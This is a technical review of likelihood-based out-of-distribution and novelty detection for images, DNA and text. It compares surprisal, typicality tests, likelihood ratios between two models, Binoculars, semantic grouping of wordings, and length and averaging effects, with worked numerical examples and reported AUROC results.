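Zhang and colleagues accept that Glow assigns house numbers a higher probability than photographs, but they deny that this is evidence about photographs. They argue that we wouldn't expect to find a house number in CIFAR-10 even if the collection were infinitely large, so the true distribution gives house numbers a probability of zero. On their view, any model that gives them a high probability is wrong. The 100 heads are different, because the coin can produce them.

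A small error in a model can make novel items more probable than normal ones. Zhang and colleagues imagine a source that produces one million different items, all equally likely, and a novel source with 10,000 items that the first never produces. A perfect model gives each normal item a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the model moves 1% of its probability to the novel items, each of them receives 0.01 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶, and each normal item drops to 0.99 · 10⁻⁶. Every novel item is now more probable than every normal one, but the average surprisal of normal items has risen only from 13.8155 to 13.8256 nats. With 100 novel items, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average rises only to 13.8156. Novel items would make up about one in 100 samples from the first model and one in 10,000 from the second.

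Smooth images may be in this position, since far fewer combinations of pixels form a smooth picture than a textured one. The usual evaluation would not reveal the error either. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that nobody knows the entropy of real images, so nobody can tell how much of a model's surprisal is due to error. Zhang and colleagues also trained an image model to give specific novel images low probability, and found that its likelihood on normal images could stay high. A model can therefore fit photographs well without giving novel images higher likelihood than normal ones.

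On this account, the two-sided test still works because errors push novel images to unusually high likelihoods, which the test detects whether or not typicality is involved. Wang and colleagues treat their test's success as support for typicality, but it would succeed under either explanation. A perfect model would still rank house numbers as highly probable if they resemble 100 heads, whereas it would give them zero probability if Zhang and colleagues are right, and a one-sided threshold would then be enough.

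For images, model error seems the better explanation, though Zhang and colleagues admit that no one can test the assumption that photographs and house numbers never overlap. The assumption is harder to defend for text, because people occasionally write almost anything, including a page of one repeated word. A correct model of human writing should therefore give such a page some probability.

Zhang and colleagues have a second objection that applies even to the coin. Supporters of typicality exclude 100 heads because the typical set already holds nearly all the probability. But one could replace a single sequence of 60 heads in the set with 100 heads. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, and the removed sequence would now count as novel. (Zhang and colleagues use a coin that lands heads 75% of the time.) They are right that a high total probability doesn't single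 out the typical set. But 100 heads is still suspicious, because a two-headed coin would produce it every time, whereas no obvious mechanism favors one jumbled sequence of 60 heads over another. That is a reason to compare two models with a likelihood ratio rather than measure the distance from an average.

It is also unclear how common the reversal is outside images. Kim and colleagues tested a model related to Glow on 47 tabular datasets, where it had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods (85.8%). They found almost no cases in which its likelihoods failed while other methods clearly succeeded. Their criterion is lenient, since a reversed ranking doesn't count as a failure if most other methods also do poorly. They attribute the difference from images to the fact that tables usually have fewer than 100 columns, and that these columns are less correlated than neighboring pixels. Long texts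 are more like images than tables in both respects.

### Which entropy to use

A two-sided test needs a center, which could be either the cross-entropy of normal text under the model, H(p, q), or the model's own entropy, H(q), over the text it generates. The two are equal for a perfect model. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) explains why they can be far apart for a very good but imperfect model.

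Suppose normal texts are 1,000 tokens long, with an average surprisal of 3 nats per token. Suppose also that a model is perfect except that 1% of the time it generates 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its KL divergence from normal text is only 0.01 nats per text, which no ordinary evaluation would detect. But a random text has a surprisal of about 10,800 nats, compared with 3,000 for a normal text, so the model's entropy is about 78 nats higher than that of normal text.

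Ahmed and Singh cite a general bound on this mismatch. If the KL divergence is below ε per token, then for texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of M,

|H(p, q) − H(q)| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) · (T log M + log(1/ε))

For 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of 0.01 nats per token, the right-hand side of the bound is about 1,540 nats. Even uniformly random text has an entropy of only 1,082 nats, so the bound guarantees nothing here. Because it describes the worst case, its large value does not show that the mismatch is large in any particular language model.

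In the image experiments, the choice of entropy estimate made a large difference. When Nalisnick and colleagues used the average surprisal of the training images as the center, the test on clothing and letters detected 69% of novel batches of ten images and all batches of 25. When they estimated the entropy from Glow's own samples instead, it detected none of the novel batches, even with 25 images in each. The version that works therefore checks whether new items score about as high as normal ones did. This is a sensible check, but it isn't quite a test for the model's typical set and doesn't follow from the equipartition property.

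Text in the model's typical set is not necessarily normal. Meister and colleagues note that plain sampling from a language model should nearly always produce typical sequences, yet readers often find the results incoherent. Their local measure also relies on the model's entropy at each token. Human text fit the models they used, but Ahmed and Singh warn that fine-tuning can narrow the range of a model's outputs and increase the mismatch with human text. Ordinary human writing could then look too surprising at almost every token.

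## The case for comparing two models

One hundred heads look suspicious because a two-headed coin would explain them better than the biased coin does. The likelihood ratio measures how much better. It is the probability of the heads under one model divided by their probability under the other, and its logarithm here is 51.1 nats in favor of the two-headed coin.

A likelihood ratio can also detect the sequence of 60 heads followed by 40 tails, which passed the two-sided test. The alternative model can be a coin whose first flip is fair and which then repeats its previous result 98% of the time. This model gives the sorted sequence a log-probability of −6.6 nats, compared with −67.3 for the biased coin, so the log-ratio is 60.7 nats. For an ordinary sequence with 60 heads and 48 switches, the log-ratio is −122 nats. However, this method works only if someone thinks to use a repeating coin as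 the alternative.

### What the second model cancels

Suppose new texts come from a source s, and a model q of the reference data scores them. In their average surprisal, H(s) + KL(s ‖ q), the entropy reflects how varied the texts are and the KL divergence how foreign they are to q. A single surprisal mixes the two. If a second, more general background model b scores the same texts, the entropy cancels:

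average of log [b(x) / q(x)] = KL(s ‖ q) − KL(s ‖ b)

The result is positive when the background model fits the new texts better than the reference model does.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use the same split to explain why image models give house numbers high likelihood. When they added random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy, the AUROC of plain likelihood climbed from a very low value to nearly 100%. (Noise also makes the pictures more foreign, so the experiment doesn't isolate entropy.)

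Suppose a reference model is trained on the minutes of a town council and a background model is trained on general English. Two new texts have 20 tokens each. The first is the minutes of a meeting, and 10 of its tokens belong to rare names. Both models give each name token a probability of 0.001. For each of the other 10 tokens, the reference model gives a probability of 0.5 and the background model gives 0.1. The second text is a knitting pattern. The reference model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.0224, and the background model gives each 0.1.

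| Text | Surprisal, council model | Surprisal, background model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes with rare names | 76.0 | 92.1 | −16.1 |
| Knitting pattern | 76.0 | 46.1 | +29.9 |

Both texts have a perplexity of about 45 under the council model, so no perplexity threshold can separate them. The ratio separates them easily because both models assign the names the same probability, which cancels out.

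### Background models for DNA

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this idea to recognize DNA sequences from bacteria that nobody had discovered when the model was trained. An LSTM trained on 10 known classes of bacteria reached an AUROC of only 62.6%. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which differs widely between bacteria but is a poor indicator of whether a class is new.

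The likelihood-ratio method assumes that each input consists of two independent parts, a background part and a "semantic" part. If both models give the background part about the same probability, it cancels out of the ratio. The background model is a second LSTM trained on the same DNA after some of the letters, typically 10% to 20% in the experiments, are replaced at random. This destroys the characteristic patterns but roughly preserves the overall composition. The ratio raised the AUROC to 75.5%, compared with 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. On photographs and house numbers, it raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93.0%.

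Training the background model requires choosing how many letters to replace and how strongly to regularize. Ren and colleagues tuned both settings on 60 other classes of novel bacteria, so their method indirectly used examples of novelty. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) criticizes the need for these settings and the requirement that both models capture the background equally well.

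### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The theoretical argument for ratios is older than any of these models. Suppose that every text comes either from a normal source with distribution p_in or from a novel source with distribution p_out, and that we know both. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test flags x if

p_out(x) / p_in(x) > t

where the threshold t sets the false-positive rate. No other test with the same false-positive rate misses fewer novel texts. Since this holds at every false-positive rate, the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

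The ratio also gives the probability that a flagged text is novel, provided one knows the share α of novel texts:

P(novel | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α · ratio))

If one text in 1,000 is novel, a ratio of 1,000 means a probability of about 50%.

The lemma assumes a specific alternative, p_out. No single test is best against every alternative to p_in. In practice p_out is unknown, so researchers use a proxy.

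Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is therefore the principled test, not a fix for likelihood. They consider plain likelihood reasonable for finding outliers, but treat deciding which of two sources an item came from as a different task. In that task, they see no paradox when novel items get high likelihood, because this can happen even with a perfect model, as the 100 heads illustrate.

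They also show that several supposed fixes are likelihood ratios with different proxies. Ren and colleagues use a model of perturbed data as the proxy. Another method uses the length of a compressed file, which is equivalent to a proxy that assigns high probability to easily compressed items. Plain likelihood is also such a ratio, with a constant as its proxy.

This account of the form a test should take is convincing, but the lemma's guarantee is weaker once a proxy replaces p_out. The ratio is then optimal for detecting samples from the proxy, and these may differ from the novelties that occur. In the DNA experiment, Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell normal sequences from perturbed ones. With perfect training, its log-odds would rank sequences exactly as the ratio does, but its AUROC on the new bacteria was only 63.5%. Success at separating normal from perturbed DNA evidently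 does not guarantee success at detecting undiscovered bacteria.

### A language model and its fine-tuned version

Zhang and Wischik later tested a natural proxy for text. With Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, they used a pretrained language model as the background model and a version fine-tuned on normal text as the reference model. The score is

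S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The method assumes that novel texts will still be ordinary human language, which the pretrained model covers broadly. Many organizations already have both the pretrained and fine-tuned models, so it may need no further training. The results below are AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned without any novel examples.

| Normal text | Novel text | Likelihood | Ratio |
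|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from movie reviews | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | Full movie reviews | 75.5% | 100.0% |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Weather and restaurant requests | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its 150 categories | 82.1% | 91.7% |
| Enron email | Spam | 72.1% | 99.1% |
| SpamAssassin email | Spam | 96.4% | 96.0% |
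| Text messages | Spam | 96.0% | 86.6% |

The first two rows are the most striking but the weakest evidence. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) reached AUROCs above 99% with newsgroup posts as normal text, using only distances between internal representations in a single model without fine-tuning. Telling newsgroup posts from other kinds of text is evidently easy. The assistant requests are a harder test because the normal and novel ones come from the same domain. On these requests, the ratio clearly beats plain likelihood, but on CLINC150 a method that uses category labels does better still (98.2%).

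Text length may also have affected the results. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the reversed likelihood ranking in the first row to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences. But the ratio, as they define it, also depends on length. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on normal text by 0.3 nats per token, a normal post of 300 tokens has a log-ratio of −90 and an equally normal post of 20 tokens has a log-ratio of −6, so short posts look more novel. The study did not compare texts of equal length. Length can strongly affect other detectors too. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) found that the AUROC of one score based on internal representations fell from 91.9% to 53.0% on text-message spam when he matched lengths, although another score barely changed.

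The last row shows what happens when the proxy is wrong. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, so their messages are improbable under both models and the improbability cancels. Fine-tuning the background model on spam raised the AUROC from 86.6% to 100.0%, as one would expect from the lemma when the alternative resembles the actual novelties. But someone with examples of spam can also train an ordinary classifier, and one such classifier reached 99.7%.

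Question answering produced the least consistent results. The researchers tried to detect general-knowledge questions with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. The ratio for the question alone had AUROCs of 21.4% and 13.0% on two sets of questions, which means it usually ranked the general-knowledge and mathematics questions the wrong way round. They then had the fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer given the question, which raised the figures to 73.9% and 75.1%. With a model fine-tuned on law, the same score had AUROCs of only 39.2% and 13.1%, while scoring the answer without the question gave 90.8% and 88.8%. The researchers recommend this last version because it did at least moderately well in all these tests, but they chose it after seeing the results. In one case in their full results, it drops to 49.6%, which is no better than guessing.

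An earlier study using GPT-2 found that the ratio performed worse than another method. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's small size, but their own comparison of two larger models gives little support for a general benefit from scale. Increasing the model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters left the CLINC150 result almost unchanged (91.5%) and lowered the text-message result to 81.0%.

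No one seems to have independently replicated the method. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists it without testing it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls it the closest to its own setting, but replaces the fine-tuned model with a small model of internal activations. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses internal representations and includes CLINC150 among its tests.

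### Binoculars

Detecting machine-written text poses a similar problem. Such text usually has low perplexity, but an unusual prompt can raise it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 paragraph about a capybara astrophysicist. A detector without access to the prompt assigns this combination a low probability and so classifies the paragraph as human-written.

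Their score, Binoculars, divides the average surprisal of the text by the average surprisal one would expect from a machine at the same points:

score = log-perplexity under one model / average cross-entropy between two models' next-token predictions

The two models are again a pretrained model, Falcon-7B, and its instruction-tuned version. Human text scores about 1 on average. Anything below 0.901 counts as machine-written, including the capybara paragraph, which scores 0.73.

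The denominator of the Binoculars score doesn't use the probability of the tokens that actually appear, so the score is not strictly a likelihood ratio, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma doesn't apply to it. If the two models were identical, the denominator would be the average entropy of the model's predictions, so Binoculars is closer to local typicality, with division in place of subtraction.

Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detects over 90% of ChatGPT's text while flagging only 0.01% of human text. *RepreGuard* (2025), a later paper that introduces a rival detector, reports that Binoculars had an average AUROC of 92.2% but caught only 58.2% of machine text at a strict false-positive limit. Binoculars also misclassifies some famous texts that models have memorized. The US Constitution scores 0.76, and 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fall on the machine side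 of the threshold.

### Who chooses the background model

An obvious objection to all these methods is that their results depend on the second model. Suppose the background model's training data included the rare names in the council minutes, so that it gives each name token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001. The log-ratio of the minutes then rises by 23 nats, from −16.1 to +6.9, and they now look more like general English than like council minutes, even though neither the text nor the council has changed.

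Zhang and Wischik's reply is that a single likelihood hides such a choice instead of avoiding it. For perplexity, one can work out what the hidden alternative is. A model that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of M gives each text of n tokens the probability M^(−n), so

(1/n) · log [M^(−n) / q(x)] = log perplexity(x) − log M

Since log M, the log of the vocabulary size, is the same for every text, ranking texts by perplexity is the same as ranking them by their per-token log-ratio against random typing. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the council model gives both the minutes and the knitting pattern a log-probability about 7 nats per token higher than random typing does. Few people who look for unusual documents expect to find random tokens, so a model of general English is usually a better comparison than random typing.

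The reply is correct, but it shows only that both methods need an assumption. An explicit background model lets others inspect and criticize that assumption, though it also gives researchers more settings to adjust until benchmark results look good. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose a proxy that works for many kinds of novelty.

A ratio can also rank the strangest texts too low. If both models give each of 20 garbled tokens a probability of 0.0001, the text has a surprisal of 184 nats but a log-ratio of zero, so it ranks as less novel than the knitting pattern. This makes sense for testing whether a text resembles general English more than council minutes, but someone looking for texts unlike anything in either model's training data would still need the surprisal itself.

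## The case that likelihood measures the wrong thing

Surprisal may be the wrong quantity for measuring novelty. Many of the failures so far come from an imperfect model or a poorly chosen alternative, so better modeling might fix them. The most skeptical view is that even if a model gave every sequence its true probability, its likelihoods would not necessarily track novelty.

### How a change of units reorders densities

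Le Lan and Dinh make this argument for continuous data, such as images, in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*. The density of a continuous measurement at a point is its probability per unit there. Suppose a delivery company records a van's trips over the same kilometer of road. The speed v varies between 10 and 100 km/h with a density of 0.434/v, so the density is higher for slow trips than for fast ones. The company could equally well record each trip's duration in minutes, which is 60/v.

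| Trip | Density by speed (per km/h) | Density by duration (per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h, 6 minutes | 0.0434 | 0.072 |
| 100 km/h, 0.6 minutes | 0.0043 | 0.724 |

The slow trip has ten times the density of the fast one when the logbook records speeds, but a tenth when it records durations. A detector that flags low densities would flag fast trips in the first logbook and slow trips in the second, although both logbooks hold the same information and both densities are exact.

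For any smooth invertible change of coordinates f,

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

In several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f stretches the space around x, replaces the derivative. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any ranking of the points, there are coordinates in which the densities follow that ranking. Other coordinates make the density the same everywhere, so the two-sided test can't tell points apart either. Requiring the data to keep the same overall distribution doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can preserve the distribution and still swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly.

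"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" proposes that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an item is judged anomalous shouldn't depend on how it is encoded. Density thresholds and typicality tests both violate this principle. Likelihood ratios satisfy it, because changing the encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

These theorems show that density isn't guaranteed to detect anomalies, but they don't show that it fails in the coordinates people use. Le Lan and Dinh concede that hardly anyone designs features to fool a detector. They worry instead that an image's usual coordinates are determined by cameras, file formats and resizing, which nobody chose with anomalies in mind.

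### Relabeling and grouping

A text has a probability instead of a density, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. If someone encrypts every message with a fixed one-to-one code, each encrypted message has exactly the probability of the original, and a perfect model ranks the messages as before. (Perplexity can still change if the code changes the number of tokens.)

Grouping is different because treating several sequences as one adds their probabilities, and splitting one into several divides its probability. Le Lan and Dinh mention the choice of language, tokenization, and the reduction of words to dictionary forms as arbitrary decisions of this kind. They illustrate the problem with an image in which about one pixel in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark gray. The rest are spread evenly over what amounts to 1,000 shades of black. (The paper prints a far smaller share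 of white pixels, but only a share of about one in 1,000 gives the densities it reports.) A person would call the white pixels odd. But each shade of black is as rare as white, so both the one-sided and the two-sided test flag only the dark gray, which is barely visible against the black.

Likelihood can rate a rare event as less novel than a routine one when the routine event can be worded in many ways. Suppose a night guard files one message per shift. On 98% of nights nothing happens, and the guard reports this in one of 100 equally likely wordings. On the other 2%, someone has switched off the fire alarm, which the guard always reports in the same sentence. Each routine message has a probability of 0.98%, so the alarm message, at 2%, is about twice as likely as any of them.

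| Message | Probability of the wording | Surprisal of the wording (nats) | Probability of the meaning | Surprisal of the meaning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 100 "quiet night" wordings | 0.0098 | 4.63 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| "Alarm off" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

A perfect model of these messages assigns higher surprisal to every quiet-night message than to the disabled-alarm message, so surprisal detects disabled alarms with an AUROC of 0%. The ranking stays reversed as long as quiet nights are less than 100 times as common as alarm nights. At exactly 100 times, all 101 messages have the same probability. The surprisal of the meaning ranks the alarm as the rarer event whenever quiet nights are more common.

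### Adding up the wordings

Language models do split probability this way. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes testing GPT-3 on which nation is the most populous in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada", because the rare spelling receives only a small part of the probability that belongs to the right answer.

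Their remedy is a likelihood ratio from a single model with two prompts: the probability of an answer given the question, divided by its probability after a neutral phrase. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another such set. The ratio evidently affects more than the competition between wordings.

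*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition between synonyms cannot change which option ranks first. If the two best options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, all other strings together have at most 0.2. The gap between the two options is 0.4, so adding the probability of every missing synonym to the second option would not put it ahead. This helps with multiple-choice questions but not with a paragraph or a plan, where nearly all the probability lies on strings other than the one that appears.

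Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, add up the wordings directly:

P(meaning) = sum of P(wording) over all wordings with that meaning

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings. To group answers by meaning, they sample several answers, often fewer than 20, and use a classifier to check whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. They tested this step on 300 answers labeled by hand, and its accuracy was 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

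They wanted to know when a model is unsure of its answer. Measuring the novelty of a given text this way is harder because it requires finding other wordings of the text's meaning, and the model may rarely express that meaning. Twenty samples will probably contain none of these wordings, and two long samples will seldom have quite the same meaning anyway.

Grouping answers by meaning removes the dependence on wording, but the groups also depend on the tool that compares the answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested common tools on sets of 1,000 pairs. A general sentence encoder scored contradictory answers, identical except for the key fact, at an average similarity of 0.91. A classifier of the kind that Kuhn and colleagues used scored correct answers of very different lengths at an average of only 0.29. An encoder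 trained to compare answers to the same question improved existing uncertainty methods in 120 of 126 comparisons.

A graded measure avoids sharp boundaries between groups. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel, 2024) adjusts surprisal for similarities between words, so it also needs a way to measure similarity. If every word counts as entirely distinct, the adjusted measure reduces to ordinary surprisal. It improved predictions of reading times on some datasets, which is some evidence that readers do not treat a near-synonym of the expected word as a complete surprise.

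### Style, topic and sentiment

Perplexity responds very differently to novel style and novel content. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish background features, such as genre, from semantic features, which determine the label a classifier should assign. They compared the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the confidence of a classifier trained on the same normal texts, treating low confidence as a sign of novelty. The figures are AUROCs.

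| Normal text | Novel text | Perplexity | Low classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews of businesses | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| News from five categories | News from 36 other categories | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Encyclopedia entries from four classes | Entries from ten other classes | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews edited to reverse their verdict | 53.5% | 63.7% |

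Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons where mainly the domain changed, and worse in both comparisons with new topics. In another test, Arora and colleagues appended unrelated passages to film reviews, using passages from one source for the normal items and from another for the novel ones. Perplexity separated the novel items from the normal ones better as the passages grew longer, although the reviews themselves had not become more unusual.

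The first row shows a problem with using novelty to predict mistakes. Perplexity almost perfectly distinguishes business reviews from film reviews, but the change of subject did not hurt the classifier, which judged 93.8% of film reviews and 94.4% of business reviews correctly. In the last row, people reversed each review's verdict with as few changes as possible. These edits matter to anyone who wants to know the verdict, but perplexity barely detects them. They are hard to detect by any method, though, and even a simple classifier trained on examples of the edited reviews reached only 77.5%.

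Classifier confidence cannot replace likelihood in every case. It requires labeled normal data, and its ability to detect novelty is close to chance when only the domain changes and the classifier still classifies accurately.

### Confident output from unfamiliar input

Many systems turn one text into another, and it is tempting to treat the perplexity of the output as a sign that the input was unfamiliar. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this with a model fine-tuned to summarize BBC articles and another trained to translate English into French. Their alternative uses embeddings, the vectors by which a network represents a text internally. They averaged the vectors for each text and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to those of the training texts and another to those of a broad background collection.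 The score is

distance from the training distribution − distance from the background distribution

where both distances allow for the spread of each distribution. The table gives AUROCs for scores computed on the output.

| Task | Novel input | Perplexity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 95.8% |
| Summary | Stories from Reddit | 90.9% | 99.8% |
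| Translation | Medical texts | 36.3% | 84.5% |
| Translation | Computing texts | 34.3% | 95.1% |
| Translation | Legal texts | 39.2% | 35.5% |

The summarizer's output perplexity was generally lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC articles it had been trained on. In one common failure, it summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A model may assign high probability to such a stock sentence because the sentence doesn't depend on the article. Output perplexity measures the model's certainty about its own summary, not the probability of the article. The result is therefore evidence against the common shortcut of using output perplexity as a novelty score, more than against likelihood in general.

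The alternative still uses a form of likelihood. Apart from constants, the distance from a Gaussian distribution is the surprisal of the embedding under that distribution, so the relative distance is a log-likelihood ratio computed on embeddings. The relative distance also fails on the legal texts. Ren and colleagues found that these texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so they may not have been very novel.

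### Unusual phrases and creative ones

Readers' judgments are a more direct test. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in passages by human authors and language models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found that it made sense on its own, fit its context and was novel. The researchers computed perplexity by counting word sequences in the models' trillions of tokens of training data. For each token, they used the longest preceding context that occurs in the data.

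Across 8,618 ratings, an increase of one standard deviation in log-perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. About 91% of the ratings for expressions in the most novel quarter were not "creative", but this is weaker evidence against perplexity than it seems, because only 7% of all ratings called an expression novel and any large group would be mostly uncreative. The stronger evidence is that about a quarter of the expressions a writer judged creative had below-average perplexity. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer admired for conveying emotional distance with ordinary words.

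A high score can also indicate originality in text from one source and a mistake in text from another. In passages from the two open models, expressions with higher perplexity were less likely to fit their context, but there was no such relationship in human writing.

The connection is even weaker for whole stories. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models on 11 qualities, including novelty and surprise. Perplexity under a language model had weak negative correlations with almost all of them, and the strongest was −0.23, for effectiveness. Averaging over a whole story may hide the few sentences that surprised readers, so this doesn't contradict the positive result for short expressions.

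### One wrong token in a long sequence

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that averaging can hide an error completely. Their model has to copy a string of zeros and ones, and it always outputs the more probable bit. They assume it is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, and that its method of encoding positions meets a technical condition that most current methods satisfy.

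Suppose such a model correctly copies every beginning of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length N, there is another string of length N that the model copies wrongly but for which

average surprisal of the correct copy < −log(1 − γ) + ε

The proof relies on continuity. In a long prompt, changing one bit hardly affects the model's predictions, so a model that confidently copies 1,000 zeros will also write 1,000 zeros when the last bit should be a one. If it gives zero a probability of 0.999 at every position, the 999 correct predictions add a total of 1.0 nats to the negative log-likelihood and the wrong one adds 6.9. The average over 1,000 bits is 0.0079 nats, for a perplexity of 1.008. With only ten bits, the same mistake would give a perplexity of 2.0.

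Veličković and colleagues observed the same trend in a small model trained on copying and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The theorem concerns correctness, but the same problem affects novelty scores. One changed figure may be the only unusual thing in a long contract, and averaging over the whole text can leave perplexity almost unchanged. In the example, total surprisal still rises from 1.0 to 7.9 nats, so the result counts against averaging more than against likelihood. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their argument rests mainly on the averaging.

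They also show that perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.999, while another is right 70% of the time and always gives its answer 0.7. The first has a higher perplexity (2.00) than the second (1.84), because when it is wrong it has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.001. Someone who selects a model by its perplexity on normal data would therefore choose the second.

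### Likelihood on learned representations

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) reply that likelihood isn't inherently flawed and that the problem is computing it on raw pixels. They use a pretrained encoder to turn each image into a vector, then fit a diffusion model to the vectors of normal images. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data in small steps, and it can be used to calculate likelihoods with high accuracy. On raw pixels, their diffusion model still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs. On vectors from a network trained to classify the photographs, likelihood separated the two much better.

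A larger test used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, as normal data and four other image collections as novel data. The three encoders below were trained without labels.

| Encoder | Likelihood, average AUROC | Nearest-neighbor distance, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| DINO | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | 93.2% | 93.1% |

The results support the reply, since likelihood on a good representation performs as well as competing methods that need no labels. But the encoder matters far more than the choice between likelihood and distance. On photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the AUROC of likelihood was 99.3% with DINOv2 but 41.4% with MAE. MAE and DINO have the same architecture, produce vectors of the same size and learned from the same images, so nobody could have used those facts to predict which would work.

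This approach assumes Le Lan and Dinh's central point, that a density is informative about anomalies only in suitable coordinates and that choosing those coordinates requires prior knowledge. An encoder can also group images by mapping different ones to nearly the same vector, and its training determines which differences are lost. Ding and colleagues tested only images, but the summarization results above suggest that the approach can work for text too.

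Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an encoder can discard the differences needed to detect novelty. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training images in its internal representation. The AUROC was only 53.7%, because training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs. With larger classifiers, keeping only the directions in the representation that best separated normal images from a known kind of novel image raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for one kind of novelty made detection of the others worse, and selecting them requires examples of the novelty to be detected.

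## Whether length and tokenization effects can be corrected

When a model copies 1,000 bits and gets one wrong, the average surprisal barely changes, even though the model gave the correct bit a very low probability. Averaging causes this problem, so combining the token surprisals differently might fix it. The same may be true of other scoring errors that depend on text length or tokenization.

### Sums, averages and short texts

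Every token adds to a text's total surprisal, so longer texts look more novel. At 3 nats per token, an ordinary text of 100 tokens has a total of 300 nats, while ten tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have only 108. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) isolate the effect in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* by scoring multiple-choice answers with a model that gives every token the same probability. An answer's log-probability then depends only on its number of tokens, so the answer with the fewest tokens scores highest.

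Dividing total surprisal by the number of tokens removes its tendency to grow with length, but an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. If token surprisals in normal text are independent, with a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of 3/√n. A detector that flags averages above 4 nats would therefore flag short normal texts much more often than long ones.

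| Tokens in the text | Standard deviation of the average (nats) | Distance from the mean to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.1 standard deviations |
| 100 | 0.30 | 3.3 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10.5 standard deviations |

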